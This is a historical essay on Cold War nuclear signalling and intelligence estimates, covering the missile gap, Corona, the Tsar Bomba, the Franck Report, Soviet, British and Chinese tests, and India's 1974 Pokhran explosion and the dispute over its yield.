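A launch can still give an observer good reason to worry more about a large force. Suppose that before Sputnik an American analyst sees a 50 per cent chance that the Soviet Union has no rocket of this kind, a 40 per cent chance that it will field a handful, and a 10 per cent chance that it will field hundreds. The launch rules out the first possibility but gives no information about numbers, so the other two keep their ratio of four to one. They rise to 80 and 20 per cent, which doubles the chance of a large force.

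Suppose an analyst sees a 20 per cent chance that the Soviet Union has hundreds of missiles rather than a handful, and Khrushchev then announces mass production. The analyst is certain he would say this if he had hundreds. If the analyst also thinks there is a 90 per cent chance he would say it with only a handful, the estimated chance of a large force rises to only about 22 per cent. If the analyst thinks the chance of such a bluff is 10 per cent, the estimate rises to about 71 per cent.

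Sputnik made Soviet missile claims easier to believe, because it had embarrassed those who doubted the ICBM announcement of August 1957. But while Sputnik demonstrated the rocket's power, nobody outside the Soviet Union could count its missiles in 1959, so the government could have told the truth about its rocket and still lied about how many missiles it had. In June 1959, CIA analysts who studied the Soviet statements accepted as fact that mass production had begun.

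Public displays can also mislead observers about how many weapons a country has. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* describes an earlier scare, the "bomber gap" of 1955 to 1958, which American officials later blamed on a Soviet deception at an air show. In the usual account, the Soviets flew the same bombers past more than once.

### The American estimates

U.S. officials were alarmed before Khrushchev boasted about mass-producing missiles. The Gaither Report of November 1957 exaggerated Soviet missile strength, and the following month the Washington Post ran a front-page story headlined "Secret Report Sees U.S. in Grave Peril". *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise* connects that story with the missile-gap charges of the 1960 election. A National Intelligence Estimate in August 1958 put the number of ICBMs the Soviet Union could have at 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962.

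Later estimates were lower, and the agencies disagreed more openly. The table gives their figures for Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961. The August 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Low end of the range | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 (CIA) | 50 | 200 |
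| June 1961 | 50–100 | "A few" | At least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (strength at that date) | No dissent | About 50 |
| Actual number | 4 | | |

The early figures were all estimates rather than counts. In the February 1960 estimate, analysts based the low projection on the output of one factory and the high projection on two. They also assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy the R-7 widely, because it kept testing the rocket. Parkinson and Potter call this assumption a mistake based on the strongest evidence then available. The R-7 was also the main launcher for the Soviet space programme, so continued flights did not necessarily mean that missile bases would follow.

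The rate of Soviet missile testing was more informative, and it suggested a smaller force. A panel of outside experts led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft had expected a total of 30 to 40 test flights by July 1959. When the panel met that August, there had been only 25, and it concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort.

By April 1960 an interagency group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites but could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's research on missile production, estimated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and there was no sign of them.

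The services drew opposite conclusions from this. Air Force intelligence believed that the search had missed the evidence and that Soviet leaders wanted decisive military superiority. The Army's intelligence chief thought the failure to find anything was important. In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, later published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, he objected that setting aside negative evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He was right, though each service also had money at stake. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in the estimate and say they supported the services' short-term interests. A large Soviet missile force was a good argument for more American missiles and bombers, which the Air Force would operate.

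Historians still debate how much Kennedy knew when he campaigned on the gap. He kept using the argument after Allen Dulles of the CIA briefed him in July 1960, but the official forecast at the time was still at least 140 Soviet launchers within a year. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* therefore finds little fault with his numbers, which came from the intelligence agencies, and more with his suggestion that a new president could change the underlying situation.

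### How the U-2 and Corona settled the count

The U-2 spy plane could find Soviet missile sites, but it could not rule out their existence elsewhere because it had never covered large parts of the country. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 before its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, could photograph suspected sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. Parkinson and Potter think those pictures could have undermined the existing estimates by revealing a second type of ICBM.

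Corona, a secret series of satellites that returned exposed film to earth, took over that August. The first successful camera mission carried 20 pounds of film, and a December mission photographed an ICBM site. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. Analysts could recognize launch sites because they resembled the installations at the test ranges. By September 1961 the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Photographs of those areas that showed no launch sites were evidence against a large ICBM force.

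Other evidence also suggested that the Soviet Union had few ICBMs. In October 1960 a new missile exploded at Tyuratam, and the dead apparently included Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces. American analysts gradually worked out that the Soviet Union was developing a replacement for the R-7, whose supercooled propellant could not stay in the rocket for long. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the great ICBM force was practically nonexistent, but that the country would eventually have many missiles.

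In *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), issued on 21 September, US intelligence agencies revised their estimate to 10–25 Soviet ICBM launchers. They judged that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of the cumbersome R-7s and to speed up work on a smaller missile. If so, Khrushchev announced mass production at about the time his government was deciding against it.

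### Gilpatric's speech

Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, later told the broadcaster WGBH that he and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had concluded by February or March 1961 that the gap was in America's favour. He may have remembered them as more certain than they were, because in June US intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. The September estimate gave the administration stronger evidence that the United States was ahead. Within four days, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the missile gap, reported that the figure was now "well under 50".

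On 21 October Gilpatric addressed a business audience at Hot Springs, Virginia. In the excerpts printed in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he listed 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles. He said that after a surprise attack the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could hit in a first strike. The excerpts contain no figure for Soviet missiles and no mention of satellites.

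A speech is normally cheap talk, but Khrushchev could check this one because he knew how few ICBMs he had. An American government that still believed he had hundreds would hardly have spoken so confidently, so the speech was good evidence that Washington had found out. It also kept Corona secret, much as Green and Long describe states revealing what they can do while hiding how they do it.

In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Gilpatric said the administration intended the speech to show Moscow that it would stand firm in the Berlin crisis and to persuade NATO allies to strengthen their non-nuclear forces. Kennedy read the text beforehand, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, made changes. Rodion Malinovsky, the Soviet defence minister, responded by accusing the United States of preparing a surprise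 nuclear attack.

### The 50-megaton test

On 30 October, nine days after the speech, a Soviet bomber flew to Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic and dropped the most powerful bomb ever exploded, later known as the Tsar Bomba. Khrushchev had approved the project in July and announced the test on 17 October, before Gilpatric spoke, so it was not planned as a reply to him. In *An unearthly spectacle*, Wellerstein (2021) links the decision to Berlin, the weakness of the Soviet missile force and Khrushchev's wish to look tough.

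The bomb was a hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off fusion. Its designers meant it to yield 100 megatons, or 100 million tons of TNT. In most such bombs, at least half the energy comes from a final stage in which fast neutrons from the fusion split uranium-238 atoms. The physicist Andrei Sakharov had his team replace that uranium with lead, which does not fission. This cut the yield to 50 megatons and greatly reduced the fallout.

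The explosion was an index of Soviet bomb designers' ability, because a country without that ability could not have produced the blast. They had built a device of unprecedented size in about four months. It was reasonable to infer that they could also build the 100-megaton version, though the test did not prove it. Nor did the test demonstrate any missile capability, since the bomb weighed 60,000 pounds, ten times as much as the R-7's warhead, and was carried partly outside a specially modified aircraft.

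It had little military use because of the way blast spreads. The distance at which a bomb does a given amount of blast damage grows with the cube root of its yield:

distance ∝ yield^(1/3)

Going from 10 to 100 megatons multiplies the range of blast damage by about 2.15. Wellerstein gives 9.4 miles for medium damage from the smaller bomb and 20.3 miles for the larger. The damaged area grows about 4.6 times. Ten 10-megaton bombs would weigh about as much as one 100-megaton bomb and could damage more than twice the area. The range of heat damage grows faster with yield than that of blast damage, so the smaller bombs have less of an advantage in starting fires.

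The White House dismissed the test, saying there was "no mystery about producing a 50-megaton bomb". Declassified files that Wellerstein examined show that the government was much more interested in private. American laboratories were soon estimating what a similar bomb would require, and in 1962 a scientist at the Sandia laboratory remarked that the military would like a few in the stockpile "even though no known targets justify such weapons". In March 1963 McNamara set a formal requirement for a very high-yield bomb that a B-52 could carry, but the United States never fielded one.

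### What the bluff gained and cost

Scholars disagree about how deliberate the deception was. Mihalka disputes Horelick and Rush's account in a study held by the Reagan Library. He finds little evidence tying Soviet statements and missile deployments directly to a programme of deception, though he does see a systematic pattern. Penkovsky's report supports the idea that Khrushchev meant to mislead, but it doesn't show that an organized campaign lay behind each boast.

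The missile claims gained Moscow little politically. In late 1958, Khrushchev set a six-month deadline for a German peace treaty, but the campaign faded when NATO held together. The claims may have helped deter an attack while the Soviet Union waited for a better missile, but there is no good way to test that.

The bluff's drawbacks are easier to see, although it was only one cause of the American build-up. Air Force leaders first wanted several thousand Minuteman missiles, a new American ICBM, and later asked for 2,000, but McNamara settled on 1,000. An American intelligence estimate from October 1963, published by the Office of the Historian, put the number of operational Soviet ICBM launchers at 105 to 120. Fear of a gap helped the American programmes to grow, but Gilpatric had stopped believing in a Soviet lead months before his speech, in which he still announced faster Polaris submarine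 deliveries and more capacity to build Minuteman. He attributed the Air Force's demands partly to its rivalry with the Navy.

The American build-up threatened to leave the Soviet Union worse off. The American Prospect describes a National Security Council meeting in July 1961 at which military and intelligence leaders presented plans for a surprise attack. Some of them apparently thought the United States might have enough missile superiority for a successful first strike by late 1963.

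Many historians think this imbalance was one reason Khrushchev decided in 1962 to put missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union had plenty of medium-range missiles, which could reach American cities from there. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, his main worry that May was the disparity in strategic power. Others stress his wish to protect Cuba after the failed American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and the political scientist Graham Allison found explanations based on the missile balance inadequate. The two motives are compatible. Khrushchev's boasts had not caused the Soviet lag in ICBMs, but after Gilpatric's speech he could no longer count on American leaders to believe them.

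## Early nuclear tests: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China, 1945–1964

Khrushchev could exaggerate his missile force because outsiders had no way to count it. Bluffing is harder with a nuclear explosion, since no country can produce one without a working device. Even so, not all of the first nuclear powers wanted their tests to attract attention, and the British government let the public misunderstand what it had exploded.

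### The demonstration that the United States did not hold

In June 1945, after Germany had surrendered, officials in Washington were deciding how to use the first atomic bombs against Japan. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bombs, had not yet tested one. On 11 June, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the officials a secret report. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations.

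The Franck Report was mainly concerned with the Soviet Union and the years after the war. It called for an international agreement to control nuclear weapons, and doubted that other countries would trust an American offer to give up the bomb if the United States had already used it in a surprise attack. After a harmless demonstration, the United States could tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." The United States would sacrifice the chance to surprise Japan to send this signal, but it could still bomb Japan later if the United Nations and the American public approved.

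But Franck and colleagues recommended this only if there was a real prospect of international control. Otherwise, they thought even a harmless demonstration might be a mistake, because an arms race would begin in earnest no later than the next morning. Until a demonstration took place, other governments would have to decide whether to spend enormous sums without knowing for certain that the "thing does work". The scientists wanted to use the delay to extend the American lead. They also saw drawbacks to waiting: Congress might not pay for a weapon nobody had seen, leaks might start the race anyway, and secrecy would make other countries suspicious.

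The Chicago scientists estimated that rivals might need three or four years after a demonstration to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. Soviet spies were already inside the Manhattan Project, so withholding a demonstration would have kept less from Moscow than the scientists supposed. According to Burr (2009), who edited a National Security Archive collection on the Soviet test, the spies' information saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

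On 31 May, the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials under Secretary of War Henry Stimson, had already rejected the physicist Ernest Lawrence's suggestion that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* lists the objections: the bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the plane, and the weapon would lose its shock value. The committee preferred to strike without warning at a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

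The Nuclear Museum recounts that Franck took his report to Washington on 12 June, where an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. The Interim Committee's four scientific advisers considered the question that week. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons, June 16, 1945*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". But they wanted the government to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and they claimed no special competence in political or military questions. On 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed its decision. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) finds that neither group seriously considered the Franck Report's recommendations on international control.

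Stimson (1947) gave the fullest account of the risk of a dud in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*. He explained that even the successful test in New Mexico in July 1945 could not prove that a bomb would work when dropped from an aircraft, because the complicated mechanism for exploding it at a set height could not be checked in a test on the ground. He thought nothing would have done more harm to the effort to obtain a surrender than a warning or demonstration followed by a dud, and added that there were "no bombs to waste".

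Stimson was defending a decision that had come under attack. The introduction to *Stimson on the Bomb* records that James Conant, the president of Harvard and a member of the committee, had urged him to answer the critics. The four advisers did not mention duds in their memorandum, but the Energy Department's history lists the fear of a dud among the objections raised on 31 May, so Stimson probably did not invent it afterwards.

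The two sides largely had different audiences in mind. Franck's group wanted to reassure governments that would have to negotiate over nuclear weapons after the war, while the committee wanted to frighten a government that was still fighting. A single harmless explosion would have been a weaker threat because it would have shown Japan that the bomb worked, but not that the United States would drop one on a city or how many more it had.

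The course of the war gives some support to the committee. After an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August, Japan did not surrender until the Soviet Union had declared war and a second bomb had destroyed Nagasaki, so an explosion in a desert would probably not have been enough by itself. This does not rebut the Chicago scientists' other argument, about how the attack would affect the chances of international control.

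### The Soviet test that Truman announced

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and did not announce it. Burr, citing the historian David Holloway, explains that Soviet leaders did not want to give the United States a reason to speed up its own nuclear programme. They also did not know that the Americans could detect the explosion.

The United States had been building a detection system since September 1947, when Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, gave the job to the air force. Weather-reconnaissance aircraft flew regular routes over the northern Pacific with paper filters that trapped dust from the air. On 3 September 1949 a WB-29 flying from Japan to Alaska brought back a filter that had been exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet. Technicians measured 85 radioactive counts a minute on it, above the alarm threshold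 of 50, and 153 on a second filter from the same flight. The system's previous 111 alerts had all had natural causes, such as earthquakes.

Many at the detection centre found it hard to believe that this one was different. The CIA had estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The air force sent up more aircraft, which had collected over 500 radioactive samples by 16 September, according to Northrup and Rock's account in the CIA's internal journal. (Doyle Northrup had been the detection office's technical director.) The private company Tracerlab and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory analysed samples separately. British aircraft picked up the same cloud north of Scotland, and the US Navy found debris in rainwater in Alaska.

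Analysts dated the explosion from the debris. When uranium or plutonium atoms split, they leave a known mixture of radioactive fragments, and each kind decays at its own rate. If one kind has a half-life of a days (the time in which half of it decays) and another a half-life of b days, then after t days

ratio now = starting ratio × 2^(−t × (1/a − 1/b))

If two isotopes have half-lives of 10 and 60 days, the ratio of the shorter-lived to the longer-lived falls to about 56 per cent of its starting value in 10 days. An analyst who knows the starting ratio from earlier tests can therefore measure the current ratio and calculate how long ago the explosion occurred. Meteorologists then traced the winds backwards to find where the cloud had been on that date. The results indicated that a plutonium bomb with a natural uranium casing had exploded in Soviet Asia in the last days of August. Analysts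 later found weak signals in acoustic records, which they used to locate the explosion and estimate its yield at about 20 kilotons.

The debris was better evidence about the bomb's design than any Soviet announcement could have been, but the United States nearly failed to collect it. Northrup and Rock describe two years of disputes over the detection programme's budget, and a panel of consultants recommended cutting the research just as the debris was arriving. On 20 September, when the evidence was almost complete, CIA analysts who were not following it issued a paper in which they still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

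President Harry Truman could have kept the discovery of the Soviet test secret. His aide George Elsey interviewed him about the decision, and the notes accompany the National Security Archive's *Statement by the President* (1949). The military wanted to release the news at once. Truman held it back because he wanted to be certain, and because the British had told him they would soon devalue the pound and he thought two shocks together would be too much. Britain devalued on 18 September. On the 23rd, officials were discussing whether to wait a few more days when they learned by telephone that a rumour of the test was about to reach the public, so the White House issued the announcement immediately.

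According to the History News Network, the White House also wanted to speak first to pre-empt Soviet triumphalism. *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949) is calm in tone. Truman reminded Americans that he had always expected other countries to develop atomic energy, and he called again for international control. He referred to "an atomic explosion", not a bomb, and did not give the date or say how the United States had detected it. The Soviet Union soon learned the method anyway from its spies at the British embassy.

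Truman's statement turned a secret test into a public demonstration. The Soviet government denied the test and falsely claimed to have had the bomb earlier. Its news agency, TASS, suggested that foreigners might have noticed large-scale blasting for canals, mines and roads, and said that the Soviet Union had possessed the secret of the atomic weapon since 1947. Officials in Washington, quoted in the New Zealand Press Association's *Grave Doubts Held*, did not believe the 1947 claim, because they thought the Soviet Union could hardly have a bomb without testing it and that American instruments would have detected a test.

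### From the Soviet test to the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet fear that a test would speed up American work proved justified. After the test, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of American nuclear weapons, began reviewing its whole programme. American physicists had for years been considering a hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super". According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman seems to have heard of it only in October 1949, when the Soviet test had made the question of whether to build it urgent.

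The commission's scientific advisers met at the end of October. Their chairman, Robert Oppenheimer, explained in the *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb* (1949) that calculation and small experiments could not settle whether the Super would work without a full test. The United States therefore could not prove that the weapon worked without also showing this to other countries. Six of the eight advisers present wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop it. They thought the world would be much better off, at least for the time being, if nobody showed that such a weapon could work.

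The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting all countries to make the same pledge. They thought it might work even without inspectors, because the United States could probably detect another country's test, as it had just detected the Soviet one. But detecting tests could not have revealed secret preparations before a test, so a country that had kept its promise could have ended up years behind.

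The five commissioners also disagreed. In their November memorandum to the president (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*), they gave the Super a better than even chance of working and estimated that it would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. David Lilienthal, the chairman, opposed building it, as did two colleagues. He argued that the existing stockpile already deterred the Soviet Union and that the Super would add little to American strength. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control and build the weapon if that failed. Dean said that publicly renouncing it would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* describes how the weapon's supporters outside the commission used the same argument because they considered a Soviet hydrogen bomb inevitable.

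On 31 January 1950, Truman directed the Atomic Energy Commission, in a letter to Lilienthal, to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible, and he announced publicly that the work would continue. He also ordered a review of American strategy, which, according to the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, was to take account of the Soviet Union's probable ability to make fission bombs and its "possible thermonuclear bomb capability". The review, finished in April, called for a large increase in military spending.

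The 1949 test proved that the Soviet Union could make a fission bomb but gave no direct evidence of a hydrogen bomb. It also showed that American forecasts of Soviet progress could be badly wrong, which made it risky to assume that the Soviet Union was far from a hydrogen bomb. The test alone did not decide whether the United States would pursue the weapon, since Senator Brien McMahon and the armed services were also pressing Truman hard to develop one. But nearly everyone in the debate argued from the fact that the American nuclear monopoly was over.

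### Britain's hydrogen bomb tests of 1957

The United States exploded its first full-scale thermonuclear device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a modern two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Britain still had only fission bombs. Bell (2021) argues in *Nuclear Reactions* that Britain used its nuclear weapons to hold on to its position in the world, to reassure allies who doubted its strength, and to act more independently of the United States. British leaders also wanted the Americans to resume sharing nuclear secrets, which a 1946 American law had stopped. They had little time, because growing opposition to fallout might soon lead to a test ban.

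In April 1957 the British government stated in its annual defence paper that it had developed a megaton weapon and would soon test it. The tests, code-named Grapple, took place over the central Pacific.

| Date in 1957 | Device | Design | Approximate yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May | Short Granite | Two-stage thermonuclear | 300 kilotons |
| 31 May | Orange Herald | Large fission bomb with a little fusion fuel | 720 kilotons |
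| 19 June | Purple Granite | Two-stage thermonuclear | 200 kilotons |
| 8 November | Grapple X | Two-stage thermonuclear | 1,800 kilotons |

In a two-stage bomb, energy from a fission explosion compresses and ignites a separate package of fusion fuel. The designers of the two Granite devices had hoped for about a megaton (1,000 kilotons), but the second stage released much less energy than expected. Orange Herald produced the largest explosion of the summer and got nearly all its energy from fission. Newspapers reported that Britain had the H-bomb, and the government did not correct them.

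In 1992 the physicist Norman Dombey and the naval historian Eric Grove accused the British government of a "thermonuclear bluff", passing off a big fission bomb as a hydrogen bomb, largely to impress Washington. Lorna Arnold, a historian who worked from the weapons laboratory's records, disagreed. In her account, the Granite devices were honest attempts at a hydrogen bomb, and Orange Herald was meant to ensure that Britain had a very powerful warhead if a test ban came before the scientists had mastered the two-stage design.

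Arnold convincingly explains why the scientists built Orange Herald, but the government could have had sound technical reasons for testing it and still misled the public about what it was. The phrase "megaton weapon" was convenient for this because it describes the size of an explosion but not how the bomb works.

Orange Herald showed that Britain could build a very powerful fission bomb. It was poor evidence of a hydrogen bomb, because a country without one could produce the same blast. The United States had already shown this in 1952 with a 500-kiloton bomb that used fission alone. The public could not tell the source of the energy from the fireball or the headlines. A specialist with samples of the debris would have been much harder to mislead.

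Any bluff lasted only until November 1957, when Grapple X produced 1.8 megatons, well above the designers' prediction, and gave Britain the hydrogen bomb that newspapers had credited it with since May. The United States agreed to share weapon designs in July 1958, when Britain already had the bomb. However, Eisenhower had promised in October 1957, two weeks before Grapple X, to seek the necessary change in the law. The summer tests may have helped to persuade him, but he made the promise three weeks after Sputnik, when he had another strong reason to pool scientific effort with an ally.

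### China's test of October 1964

American officials expected China's first test and tried to reduce its effect in advance. On 29 September 1964 Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, announced that China might explode a nuclear device soon. He said the United States would detect the explosion and had already allowed for the possibility in its plans. Truman had given the same reassurance in 1949, but only after the Soviet test. Rusk's announcement made it harder for China to present its test as a surprise to Washington and gave nervous allies time to get used to the idea.

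China exploded a device of about 22 kilotons on a tower at Lop Nur, in its western desert, on 16 October 1964. Unlike the Soviet Union in 1949, it announced the test the same day, and it promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. China could make that promise whether or not it meant to keep it, but other countries could check that the explosion had happened.

The debris surprised American analysts. Corona satellites had photographed the test tower that summer, but in August the intelligence agencies judged that a test was unlikely before the end of the year. They assumed that China would use plutonium and did not yet have enough. The debris showed that the device used uranium-235 in an implosion design, in which explosives squeeze the material from all sides. China was therefore further ahead in enriching uranium than the Americans had believed. It tested a hydrogen bomb in June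 1967, less than three years after its first nuclear test.

What China would do with the bomb was much harder to judge. Bell describes a 1963 estimate in which US intelligence called major changes in Chinese foreign policy unlikely, then predicted in the next paragraph that China would feel much stronger and probably become more assertive. One intelligence official added a footnote calling the two statements "somewhat inconsistent".

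The test most alarmed India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962. Within days Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic energy programme, said in a radio broadcast that atomic bombs were cheap. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed building a bomb, but under pressure from his own party he allowed research on peaceful nuclear explosions that November. In Japan, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told the American ambassador in December that if others had nuclear weapons, it was only common sense for Japan to have them too. Taiwan started a secret weapons programme later in the decade.

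These reactions bear on the nuclear domino theory, the idea that one country's bomb leads its rivals and neighbours to build their own. Many scholars now reject the theory, chiefly because so few countries have acquired nuclear weapons. Using historical evidence from the years after the Chinese test, the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that reactive proliferation, in which a state seeks the bomb because another has it, was more common than scholars now assume. Only India built an arsenal in response, and Miller thinks this was in significant part because the United States saw the danger and worked to stop the others.

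The disagreement is partly about whether to count only finished arsenals, which gives one domino in the years after 1964, or all governments that seriously considered a bomb, which gives several. Miller's argument becomes hard to disprove if American pressure can explain every country that held back, so it has to be tested against the order of events. In Taiwan that order supports him, because the government began work on a bomb after the Chinese test and gave it up only under repeated American pressure in the 1970s and 1980s. Japan is weaker evidence, since Sato's remark did not lead to a weapons programme, and many Japanese opposed nuclear weapons whatever Washington wanted.

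Miller also argues that the domino theory allows for motives other than security, including prestige and domestic politics. India had all of these motives. Two days after the Chinese test, President Lyndon Johnson promised strong support to countries without nuclear weapons if they faced nuclear blackmail. Japan already had a defence treaty with the United States to back up such a promise, but India belonged to neither Cold War bloc. It spent the next few years seeking a firmer guarantee from the nuclear powers and did not get one.

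## India's "peaceful" nuclear explosion of 1974

India answered the Chinese test almost ten years later, on 18 May 1974, when its scientists exploded a plutonium device 107 metres below the Rajasthan desert, near the town of Pokhran. The Indian foreign secretary, Kewal Singh, telephoned the American embassy in New Delhi to report what he called a peaceful nuclear explosion. According to the embassy's cable, published by the Office of the Historian, he said that India was firmly committed to using nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and could not afford a military programme.

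Governments usually demonstrate a capability because they want to appear stronger. India showed that it could make a nuclear explosion, at some risk to its foreign aid, but immediately denied that the explosion had any military significance.

Calling the explosion "peaceful" was less strange in 1974 than it sounds now. The United States had spent years testing nuclear explosives for digging craters in its Plowshare programme, and Shastri had approved Indian research on peaceful explosions in 1964. But a device that can excavate a harbour can also be used as a weapon, and the State Department had told India in October 1970 that it could not distinguish a peaceful nuclear explosion from a weapons test.

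### The device and the secrecy

Prime Minister Indira Gandhi gave verbal approval to build the device on 7 September 1972, while touring the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre near Bombay, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001). Raja Ramanna, the centre's director, led the work, with P. K. Iyengar as his deputy. The design used 12 shaped explosive charges to squeeze a ball of plutonium to twice its normal density. The assembled device weighed 1,400 kilograms and was an experiment that India could not have delivered as a weapon.

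The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. A leak had closed India's plant for separating plutonium, so in January 1973 Ramanna shut down another reactor and took part of its fuel. In all, India had enough plutonium for three bombs at most.

No more than 75 scientists and engineers worked on the project between 1967 and 1974. Outside the team, the only Indians who certainly knew of the test in advance were Gandhi and two close advisers, both of whom had reservations about it. The army engineers who dug the shaft thought they were digging a well. In January 1974 they struck water and had to start again elsewhere. Iyengar and a colleague carried the neutron initiator, which starts the chain reaction, in a thermos bottle on a scheduled passenger flight to the site. The team deliberately kept few records, so most of these details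 come from what participants remembered many years later.

### Why American intelligence gave no warning

The United States had good reason to suspect a test was coming. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) collects the warnings. In January 1972 State Department analysts wrote that India could probably hide its preparations, because Washington had given the subject only modest priority. That June a Japanese diplomat, Ryohei Murata, told the Americans that India had decided to conduct a test in the Thar Desert. The Americans discounted this because it was not his foreign ministry's official view. A joint intelligence estimate in August put the chances that India had decided to test at "roughly even".

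In 1973 John Pinajian, an American scientist posted to India, noticed that the atomic establishment was keeping him away from its people and buildings, and suspected it was preparing a test. The embassy nevertheless reported in January 1974 that a test in the near future was less likely than in previous years, mainly because the Indian economy was in trouble.

The official inquiry, the Intelligence Community Staff's *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974), found that reporting on the subject had declined in the 20 months before the explosion. Analysts had requested satellite photographs, but nobody asked the photographic centre to study them. The inquiry also criticized the 1972 estimate, whose own findings should have led to odds of about 60 to 40 that India had decided to test, though even those odds would hardly have alarmed anyone.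 The intelligence historian Jeffrey Richelson points out in DNA's *Report CIA failed to warn of Indian N-tests and how* that Indian secrecy was also effective.

### How large was the explosion?

Homi Sethna, the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, announced a yield of 10 to 15 kilotons on the day of the test, and the official figure soon became 12. Outside estimates were lower. FAS's *First Nuclear Test at Pokhran in 1974* cites a reported American intelligence estimate of 4 to 6 kilotons. Sublette (2001), in *What Are the Real Yields of India's Test?*, reports that the seismologist Terry Wallace calculated about 4 kilotons by applying the usual hard-rock formula to a body-wave magnitude of 4.9.

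Sublette objects that other formulas for converting magnitude into yield give anything from 3.2 to 21 kilotons for the same reading. He prefers to work from the crater. An explosion close to the surface throws rock out of the ground, while a deeper one of the same size does not. To compare explosions of different sizes, engineers convert the actual depth into the depth at which a one-kiloton explosion would have had a similar effect:

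scaled depth = depth × yield^(−1/3.4)

Two Plowshare tests fall very close to the boundary between these outcomes. The figures below show what Pokhran's scaled depth would be at different yields.

| Explosion | Yield in kilotons | Depth in metres | Scaled depth in metres | Effect at the surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulky, 1964 | 0.092 | 27.1 | 54.7 | Broke the ground but threw nothing out |
| Palanquin, 1965 | 4.3 | 85.7 | 55.8 | Threw out a crater |
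| Pokhran, at the seismic estimate | 4 | 107 | 71.2 | Ground rose in a mound and sank back |
| Pokhran, at Sublette's estimate | 8 | 107 | 58.0 | Same |
| Pokhran, at the official yield | 12 | 107 | 51.5 | Same |

At 12 kilotons, the Indian explosion would have been shallower for its yield than Palanquin and in weaker rock, yet it threw out no obvious debris. At 4 kilotons, it would have been deep enough that the ground should have moved less than it did. Sublette therefore estimates about 8 kilotons, but this relies on India's reported depth and only two close comparisons. Norwegian seismic recordings indicated roughly the official yield.

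Statements by two of the people who ran the project are evidence against the official yield. Sethna said in 1996 that the yield had been much lower. Iyengar gave figures between 8 and 10 kilotons at different times, and once said the device had yielded 8 kilotons "exactly as predicted". Both men had more to gain by defending the higher number. India could settle the matter by publishing its chemical analysis of the debris, but has never done so.

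The yield matters for judging the quality of the design. A State Department intelligence summary of January 1996 called the test a "near-failure", without explaining why. Burr suggests that the scientists may have expected a bigger explosion, which is hard to reconcile with Iyengar's claim that it went as predicted. Even at the lowest estimated yield, 2 kilotons, the test showed that India could set off a nuclear explosion. Outsiders could eventually inspect the result themselves. In *Investigating the allegations of Indian nuclear test preparations in the Rajasthan desert*, Gupta and Pabian (1997) pinpointed the crater with commercial satellite photographs.

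### What the word "peaceful" achieved

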